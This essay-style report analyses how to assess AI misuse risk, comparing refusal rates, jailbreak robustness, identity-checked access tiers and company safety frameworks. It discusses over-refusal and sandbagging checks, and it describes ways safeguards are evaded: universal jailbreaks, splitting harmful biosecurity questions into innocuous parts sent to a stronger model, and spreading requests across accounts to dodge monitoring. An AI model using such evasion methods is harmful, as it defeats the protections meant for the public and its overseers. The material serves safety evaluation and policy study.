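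The obvious remedy is to keep testing. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks it has already found and has a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones. AISI recommends monitoring risk continuously while a model is in use, for example through a standing reward for reporting jailbreaks, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model if the risk gets too high. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to produce "living assessments, not stale PDFs". All of these measures rely on the developer acting on bad results. A stricter rule would make the credit lapse after a set period, or whenever the developer changes the model or a classifier, unless a new test renews it. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards still work, rather than outsiders having to show that they have failed.

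These remedies work only for closed models, since a developer cannot repair weights that people have already downloaded.

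## The case for measuring what a model is willing to do

To work out how much a safeguard reduces risk, an assessor needs to know what the model could do without it. Usually only the developer has a helpful-only version, which is trained without refusals. Outsiders can run a simpler test by sending dangerous requests to the released model and counting how many it answers. People who hold the willingness view want testers to publish these counts and compare them between models, as they already do for intelligence and price.

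### Why willingness changes the risk

Suppose a second invented model has the same capabilities as the first, so its helpful-only version also solves 70 of the 100 dangerous tasks, but its released version refuses nothing. An assessor who measures only unrestricted capability would rate the two models the same, but a person who asks plainly would solve 20 tasks with the first and 70 with the second. If most people who want to cause harm don't try to get around refusals, the second model is much more dangerous.

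The argument doesn't need refusals to stop everyone. Let *c* be the share of dangerous requests that a model answers when people ask plainly, and let *q* again be the share of refusals that people get past, now averaged over everyone who tries. The share of requests that people eventually get answered is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*

If a model answers 10% of requests at first and people get past 5% of its refusals, they end up with answers to 14.5% of requests, about a seventh of what they would get from a model that never refuses. If they get past half the refusals, they end up with answers to 55%. The model is as dangerous as one that never refuses only if people get past every refusal.

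So the case depends on the average *q* being well below 1, which fits Bengio and colleagues' expectation that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, terrorists have historically favoured tools that are accessible, cheap and simple. Terrorists with those preferences would probably rather use a model that answers the first time than spend 30 hours on a jailbreak. This evidence is indirect because it comes from terrorists' use of other technologies.

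Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, also argues that it is fairer to hold developers to account for a model's willingness to help with misuse than for its capability. Capability, much of it dual use, rises with each generation of models, but developers can make a model less willing to help with misuse between releases without making it worse at chemistry.

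### What three tests found

In summer 2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk".

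This is close to, but not quite, a comparison of two equally capable models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In one simulated network attack, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7, so that benchmark cannot show how far apart GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 are in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was probably the weaker model, but it could still be more dangerous in the hands of ordinary users, because a slightly weaker model that always answers may help a novice more than a stronger one that keeps refusing.

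GLM-5.2 was right to accept some of the tasks it accepted. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used it to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

Tech Against Terrorism tested far more models in its pilot benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had catalogued. Each model got one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks. The testers judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time.

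Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond that baseline. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind, so willingness to help did not depend only on whether a model's weights were public.

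The sample included two models whose safety training had been removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts and the overall figure of 33% includes these two, they account for about 7 percentage points of it, and the other 25 models gave meaningful help in about 28% of their responses. But nobody in the pilot rephrased a request or tried again after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these figures suggest.

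Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one by Artificial Analysis, in which testers apply common jailbreak techniques to see whether models still refuse. Artificial Analysis gives each model harmful requests and harmless requests of the same type, then combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers.

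The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child sexual abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This makes the scores easier to defend, since few people would argue that a model was right to answer, but less informative about dual-use requests, which include much of cybersecurity and biology and are where assessors disagree most.

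### What a refusal rate depends on

A refusal rate can vary a great deal with the choice of prompts, their wording or the grader. In the counter-terrorism pilot, the testers kept the technical content of a request the same and changed only the stated reason. Compliance was 17% when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Disguising the request matters even more. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, scored the same models under several conditions. GPT-5.2 got a safety score of 91.6% on standard benchmarks, 77.5% across 18 languages and 54.3% under established jailbreak attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast came last of five models on the standard benchmarks, with 66.6%, but second under attack, with 46.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.1% to 41.2%. An assessor worried about jailbreaks who relied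 on the standard benchmarks would have wrongly thought Gemini much the safer of the two.

Two results can share a benchmark's name without being comparable. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests covering behaviours such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests, whereas a widely used Stanford leaderboard sends them to models directly and scores the replies with a different classifier. The lab also lists the leaderboard's version as saturated, so it probably no longer distinguishes between the best models.

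The grader has to decide how to count answers that are neither refusals nor full compliance. In the counter-terrorism pilot, models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A crude grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might count those as refusals too, giving a refusal rate of 72%. The 57% figure is the better guide to risk, since a person who wants the content can ignore the warning.

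Test designers have tried to make grading less crude. Scale Labs' FORTRESS benchmark, which supplies one of the four public evaluations in the Safety Index, gives each prompt its own marking criteria and uses a panel of AI judges. For XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions with dangerous lookalikes, the original researchers used a four-level scale, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page. A finer scale leaves room for partial answers, but someone still has to decide how much harm a partial answer does.

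Testers also have to decide whether to grade only a model's final answer or also its thinking trace, the intermediate reasoning that some models show first. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the security firm Superagent.sh, found that Claude Opus 4.8 withstood automated attacks much better than three open-weight models, and attributed part of the gap to what the thinking traces exposed. A grader who read only the final answers could have missed this.

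For these reasons, a single refusal rate is a poor estimate of how often a model would help a real attacker. Comparisons between models are more reliable when testers use the same prompts and grader for all of them, but the Grok and Gemini results show that even then a ranking may hold for only one kind of test.

### From single questions to long tasks

Most of these tests consist of one request and one reply, but many of the most worrying uses involve an agent working through many steps. OpenAI published conversational refusal tests for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model that it would not offer as a general chatbot, but said it did not believe the tests reflected the model's real-world risk.

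A test based on single questions can underestimate or overestimate how often a model would refuse a harmful task. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of refusing at each step of such a task, independently of the other steps. A test of one step would suggest that the agent almost always complies. But over 30 steps the chance that it never refuses is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so it would abandon almost four in five attempts. Another model might refuse 95% of harmful requests when the user states them in full, but refuse nothing when the user breaks the same task into 30 steps that each look like ordinary programming.

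The steps of a real task are not independent, so nobody can calculate the result for a whole task from the result for one question. Testers have to run the whole task, which makes willingness harder to separate from ability. An agent that stops at step 12 may have refused or got stuck, and the tester has to read the record to find out which. If the agent refuses early, the tester learns little about whether it could have finished, as SaferAI found with Opus 4.7.

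### Models that refuse everything

A model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate and be useless. If buyers and regulators compared models on that rate alone, developers would have a reason to make them refuse legitimate questions more often.

Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests for this reason, and gives refusals of harmful ones more weight because the harms are so serious. Whether a combined score solves the problem depends on how the tester calculates it. If refusals of harmful requests get twice the weight of answers to harmless ones, an ordinary weighted average gives 67% to a model that refuses everything and 65% to a model that refuses half the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean, which is zero if either part is zero, gives them 0% and 59%.

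Scale Labs ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and separately reports how often they refuse harmless requests. This seems better than a combined score for assessing misuse risk, because two models could have the same total even if one is dangerous and the other only refuses too many harmless requests. Scale Labs also keeps some of its prompts private to guard against developers gaming the test by training a model on the published ones.

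### Determined attackers

Critics can also use the worst-case argument to object that a test of plain requests covers the people an assessor should worry about least. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI got hundreds of universal jailbreaks to work on two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

Testers can meet part of this objection by trying to get past the refusals. OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks into requests for prohibited content and marks the answers with the same graders it uses for plain requests. Such tests can reveal differences between models with similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human guidance. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between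 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Tests with known jailbreaks are little help in predicting what an attacker who invents a new one could do. Supporters of measuring willingness can accept this because they are mostly concerned with the larger group of less skilled attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports security researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 makes advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI system served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those cases show that people planning violence already ask AI systems for help, though not that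 the attackers would have failed without AI.

The weight a refusal rate deserves depends on the type of harm. For fraud, routine hacking and attacks by lone individuals, total harm depends heavily on how many people get help, so a model that refuses most harmful requests does a lot of good. For an engineered pandemic, where one person who gets help could do most of the damage, a high refusal rate is much less reassuring.

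## The case that a refusal cannot judge intent

A model can refuse many requests and still turn away the wrong people. Suppose security engineers and vaccine researchers sent the 60 requests that the invented model refused, and criminals sent the 40 that it attempted. The refusals would have prevented no harm. People who hold the intent view think assessors should look to other safeguards, because a model has only the text of a request, which often doesn't show what the sender will do with the answer.

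### The same request from different people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer might ask it, and so might someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. In cybersecurity, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers send many of the same requests a criminal would. Explaining the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and "under what authorization".

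A model could consider the reason a user gives, but users can type any reason they like. Models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied more often when the testers claimed to be researchers, and the models could not have checked that claim from the conversation.

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request and 10 of them intend harm. A rule based only on the text has to treat them all alike. If it refuses, it stops the 10 attackers but also turns away 9,990 legitimate users. If it answers, it helps all of them. If it answers half the time at random, it helps about five attackers and turns away about 4,995 legitimate users. Under any such rule, the share of attackers it helps and the share of legitimate users it turns away add up to 100%. Better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't change that sum, because an attacker whose request looks legitimate doesn't need a jailbreak.

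The sum holds only for requests that attackers and legitimate users word identically. Where the two groups tend to write differently, a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Developers also choose which error to make more often. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. It suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 under a US export-control order and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said the classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

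### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Attackers can make their requests look more like everyone else's by splitting a project into smaller questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Before he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb.

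To measure how well splitting works, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. They then simulated an attacker with a small open-weight model that could not answer the questions itself. The small model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers.

| Stronger model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct with the best splitting method |
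|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into smaller ones made the most difference against GPT-5, which gave the fewest correct answers when asked directly and resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered 48% of the smaller questions. Testing it with only the original questions would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

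The experiment supports the claim that a model can refuse a harmful question and still supply much of the answer. In the formula for the invented model, splitting raises *q*, the share of refusals that an attacker gets past, even though no single refusal fails. The results don't show that half of all harmful projects would succeed this way, because the questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers will have been guesses, and answering a question about a pathogen is much easier than producing one. Developers have also released much stronger models since the experiment.

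### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or the attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

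They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. So they want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

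Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that aligning models is not useless.

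Narayanan and Kapoor make a concession in a footnote that matters more for assessing misuse risk. A model cannot know whether the person in an intimate image consented to it, so it can refuse the non-consensual images only by refusing them all. They think that trade-off is worthwhile, although they would not say the same about emails. So a refusal can be worth having even if the model cannot judge intent, provided that turning everyone away does less harm than helping the few who would misuse it.

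Anthropic applies this reasoning to hacking. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block ransomware, malware development and attacks on physical infrastructure for all users, although defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. Refusing 9,990 legitimate requests to stop 10 harmful ones may be easy to justify when the requests are for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The intent argument is stronger for routine security work and general biology, where refusing everyone would block a great many useful requests. Splitting a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests makes refusal harder to justify, because a developer can reasonably refuse the original request but not the smaller ones.

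### Checking the customer

If the text of a request does not show the user's intent, a developer has to look for evidence of it elsewhere. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggested, as a hypothetical, that users might have to prove who they are, for example that they are certified cybersecurity experts, before using certain capabilities.

Wybitul described how a system that checks users' credentials might work. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each requires. When a model's answer falls into a category, the system checks whether the user has supplied that proof, and refuses if not. In his example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that established identity services cost under $2 per user.

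In the example of 10,000 identical requests, suppose 90% of the legitimate users pass the check and one of the 10 attackers does. The developer now helps 8,991 legitimate users and one attacker. The share of attackers helped and the share of legitimate users turned away add up to 20% instead of 100%. The improvement comes entirely from information that was not in the request, and its size depends on how hard the check is to fool.

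Supporters also want developers to look at everything an account does, not just one message. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst may be able to examine hundreds of requests and sometimes compare them with a real attack. Weak evidence adds up. Suppose attackers send a certain kind of question 1.3 times as often as legitimate users do. One such question raises the chance that its sender is one of the 10 attackers from 0.1% to 0.13%. If an account sends 30 and each counts as independent evidence, the chance rises to about 72%. In practice the chance would rise more slowly, because a legitimate researcher working on one project also asks many related questions.

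Brown and colleagues found that many existing defences performed poorly against attacks split across many requests, but defences that track a user's requests over time showed promise. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to detect such attacks.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic put access tiers into practice in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. It later did the same with the 5.1 versions. Fable 5 sometimes passes a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing outright. This happens when its classifiers detect a request about offensive hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, and the user gets a notice. Cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would lift the biology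 and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

The boundary has since moved. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version released in September can look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to build exploits, code that takes advantage of those flaws, still go to a weaker model.

OpenAI gave a clear demonstration of tiers in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It sent the same request at different access levels, asking for a working exploit for a flaw that was already public, and then asked for a test of that exploit on a live website:

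| Access level | Who gets it | Write the exploit? | Run it on a live website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Everyone | No, offers defensive help instead | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Yes | No, offers defensive help instead |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger checks | Not shown | Yes |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A refusal rate for "GPT-5.5" would therefore mean little unless the tester also reported what kind of customer sent the requests.

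Both companies now have more formal tiers. The lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle one covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and the highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, though a careful attacker would not state it. OpenAI calls its tiers Daybreak Blue, for defence, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work including authorised attacks. Blue reduces refusals on several general models. Only Red also reduces them on Astra, the model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattacks.

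### What identity checks cannot do

An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A qualified tester could use approved access to attack a company that never hired them. To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams in its middle tier to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. OpenAI says wider access will depend on more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Until developers can check this for each task, they rely partly on customers' promises.

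Attackers can also get around the checks. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. According to a headline from the news site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. Spreading questions across accounts also weakens monitoring. In the example above, 30 questions from one account raise the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to about 72%, but three questions from each of ten accounts raise it to only about 0.2% per account. OpenAI now requires individual applicants to have a physical security key, which makes approved accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop approved users from misusing their own.

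Stricter checks keep out more legitimate users. Only organisations can apply for Anthropic's upper tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, so an independent security tester may not qualify. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, and that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but those questions could make up most of a virologist's working day.

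Access tiers also depend on the refusals they are supposed to replace. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a member of the public who gets past Fable's safeguards gains abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted partners. The identity check determines who should be refused, but classifiers and refusal training still have to do the refusing. So an assessor who accepts that a refusal cannot judge intent still needs to know how well those safeguards withstand attack.

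None of this works for a model that people can download, because the person running it needs no account and nobody else keeps a record of the requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. That would cover companies that run open-weight models for customers, but not someone running a copy at home. The remaining defences against that person are at the target, such as the email scanner that checks the link.

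## What company frameworks and laws say about refusals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and those rules must either count the model's refusals or leave them out. The companies adopted the rules voluntarily, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act have since built on such frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a further document on how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

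All three companies assess misuse risk in two steps, though some commit to this more clearly than others. The developer first assesses what the model could help someone do if neither refusals nor other safeguards stopped them. If the model's capabilities cross a threshold, the developer then assesses whether refusals, classifiers, monitoring and customer checks together reduce the risk enough to release the model.

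If the threshold were 60 tasks, the invented model's developer would have to justify the release even though the released version solves only 20, because the helpful-only version solves 70. The score of 20 wouldn't be enough to justify the release, because it measures only what the model does when people ask plainly.

The companies therefore take the worst-case view when they judge capability and the layered view when they judge deployment. None of the three frameworks sets a limit on how often a model may comply with dangerous requests.

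### Judging capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the person could do with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach High even if it helps no more than models already on sale.

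OpenAI's tests should approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model. Testers therefore use its strongest settings, the best supporting software, and a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways of using it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same idea in defining a Critical Capability Level as a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google DeepMind calls its assessment at this stage one of inherent risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm.

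The instructions to testers are less clear than the definition. Google DeepMind seeks to give the model suitable supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations", but its description of the tests doesn't mention using a version of the model that never refuses. A model that declined some questions would score lower, and the framework doesn't commit Google DeepMind to correcting for that. In practice, the company does check for misleadingly low scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, meaning the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and another on deliberate underperformance.

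Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the least clear about whether refusals count. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it has the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't say whether a model that could help but always refuses has that ability. In practice, Anthropic treats such a model as having it, since the company used an earlier helpful-only snapshot when refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores. But Anthropic could change this practice without breaking the policy.

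An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, was firmer and required testers to match the efforts the company expected from potential attackers. Anthropic now commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It says AI is moving too fast to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Proving that safeguards work

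OpenAI previously checked its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place. In the list of changes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach". A rerun shows whether the model refuses the test questions, but not whether a jailbreak gets past those refusals.

In its Safeguards Reports, OpenAI now has to answer each plausible way for users to cause severe harm with at least one of three claims:

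- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: when the model does help, automated systems and staff catch the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't use it to cause this kind of harm.

Under OpenAI's rule, refusals count only towards robustness, and only if they hold up under attack. OpenAI could in principle release a model that often complies with harmful requests, if it could show that monitoring catches misusers in time. The rule is therefore more flexible than a test of refusal rates, but it depends heavily on the evidence for whichever claim OpenAI chooses.

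OpenAI's framework suggests evidence such as how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, how many jailbreaks were found in earlier products, and how quickly staff fix a new one. For monitoring, testers might check how many accounts they can create without detection. OpenAI chooses a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework gives no numbers and describes its examples as illustrative.

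Google DeepMind's framework is unusual in naming refusal rates as evidence that safeguards work. Tests on a model with its safeguards in place might show that its refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks together make it unlikely that attackers could get round the safeguards. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case for models at a Critical Capability Level, but not for models at the lower tier.

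Google DeepMind's judgment also depends on factors unrelated to how well the safeguards work. It may consider how many people will get access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether another public model has the same abilities with weaker protection. The same refusals could therefore be good enough for a small private trial but not for a public launch. That seems right, since a rare jailbreak matters more when millions of people can look for it. The comparison with other models is harder to defend as a judgment about safeguards, because a competitor's weaker protection doesn't make these refusals more reliable.

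### The ASL-3 deployment standard

Under its former rules, Anthropic judged deployment against a fixed written requirement. The first version of its policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more dangerous. By October 2024, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, which covered misuse by customers, the ASL-3 security standard, which covered theft of the model's weights, or both.

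For products open to the general public, Anthropic had to put the safeguards through intensive red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and the safeguards had to pass. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic planned four layers of protection:

- access controls suited to each group of users;
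- classifiers that read requests and answers as they happen;
- slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards;
- a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

Refusal training wasn't one of the four, although Anthropic trains its models to refuse. The standard concerned whether an attacker could get through the whole system, so a model that sometimes complied could meet it if classifiers blocked its dangerous answers.

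Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and described the protections in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied the safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold. A developer can thus strengthen its safeguards before it has determined what the model can do without them.

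The protections mainly targeted universal jailbreaks. Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That judgment also led it to narrow the security standard in the same month by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to defend against. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to this risk.

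In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the standard. Anthropic had come to think that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and lets the developer choose how to make it. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that people can't reliably and sustainably get round the safeguards with jailbreaks.

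Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry. For its own models, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to stop universal jailbreaks. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

A minimum level of robustness is easier to check than a promise to do enough. But it is tied to an older safeguard, and the models behind the classifiers have become much more capable since then. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find is a worse failure if the model it unlocks can do more damage. The risk could therefore grow while the minimum stays the same, and only the broader argument would account for that.

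Anthropic also gave up a promise that did not depend on what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy that replaced it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

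Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two cases: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. "Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, a much higher threshold than being able to help with a known weapon. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

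In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it has to estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic could now release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which the old policy should have prevented, if it disclosed the risk and argued that the benefits were worth it.

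### Models with public weights

None of the three companies has a separate capability threshold for open-weight models. But if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its testers may fine-tune the model to match what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI also treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a new deployment, which needs another review if the earlier safety reports no longer apply.

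The framework doesn't forbid OpenAI from publishing the weights of a model at the High threshold, but the three claims would be very hard to support for a model that anyone can run and retrain. One kind of protection OpenAI lists might survive publication, which is removing dangerous knowledge from the model, for instance by filtering its training data. If that worked, the model would probably score lower on the capability test and might never reach the threshold. Refusals would make almost no difference to the decision to publish the weights.

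Google DeepMind's rules normally call for strong security against theft for models at a Critical Capability Level. The company can accept weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", though it acknowledges that people may be able to remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

The scope of this exception is unclear. The framework separately requires safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before any external deployment. If that requirement also covers releasing weights, Google DeepMind would have to explain how removable refusals could meet it. If the comparison of benefits and risks is enough alone, the company could publish the weights of a model it considers capable of severe harm. The stricter reading fits the text somewhat better, since the framework lists the two conditions together and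 requires both.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for open weights. However, a developer that published the weights of a model above the threshold for known weapons could hardly make the argument Anthropic recommends. Part of that argument is that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but anyone could download published weights without stealing them.

### Public rules in Europe and the United States

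Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that could pose very large-scale risks. They must sort risks into tiers defined by what a model can do, but may also consider its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. They could therefore choose whether to include some measure of willingness.

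The code's rules on testing lean towards leaving refusals out. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, and match what misusers could achieve. After release, they must give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists", though the code doesn't require them to make one.

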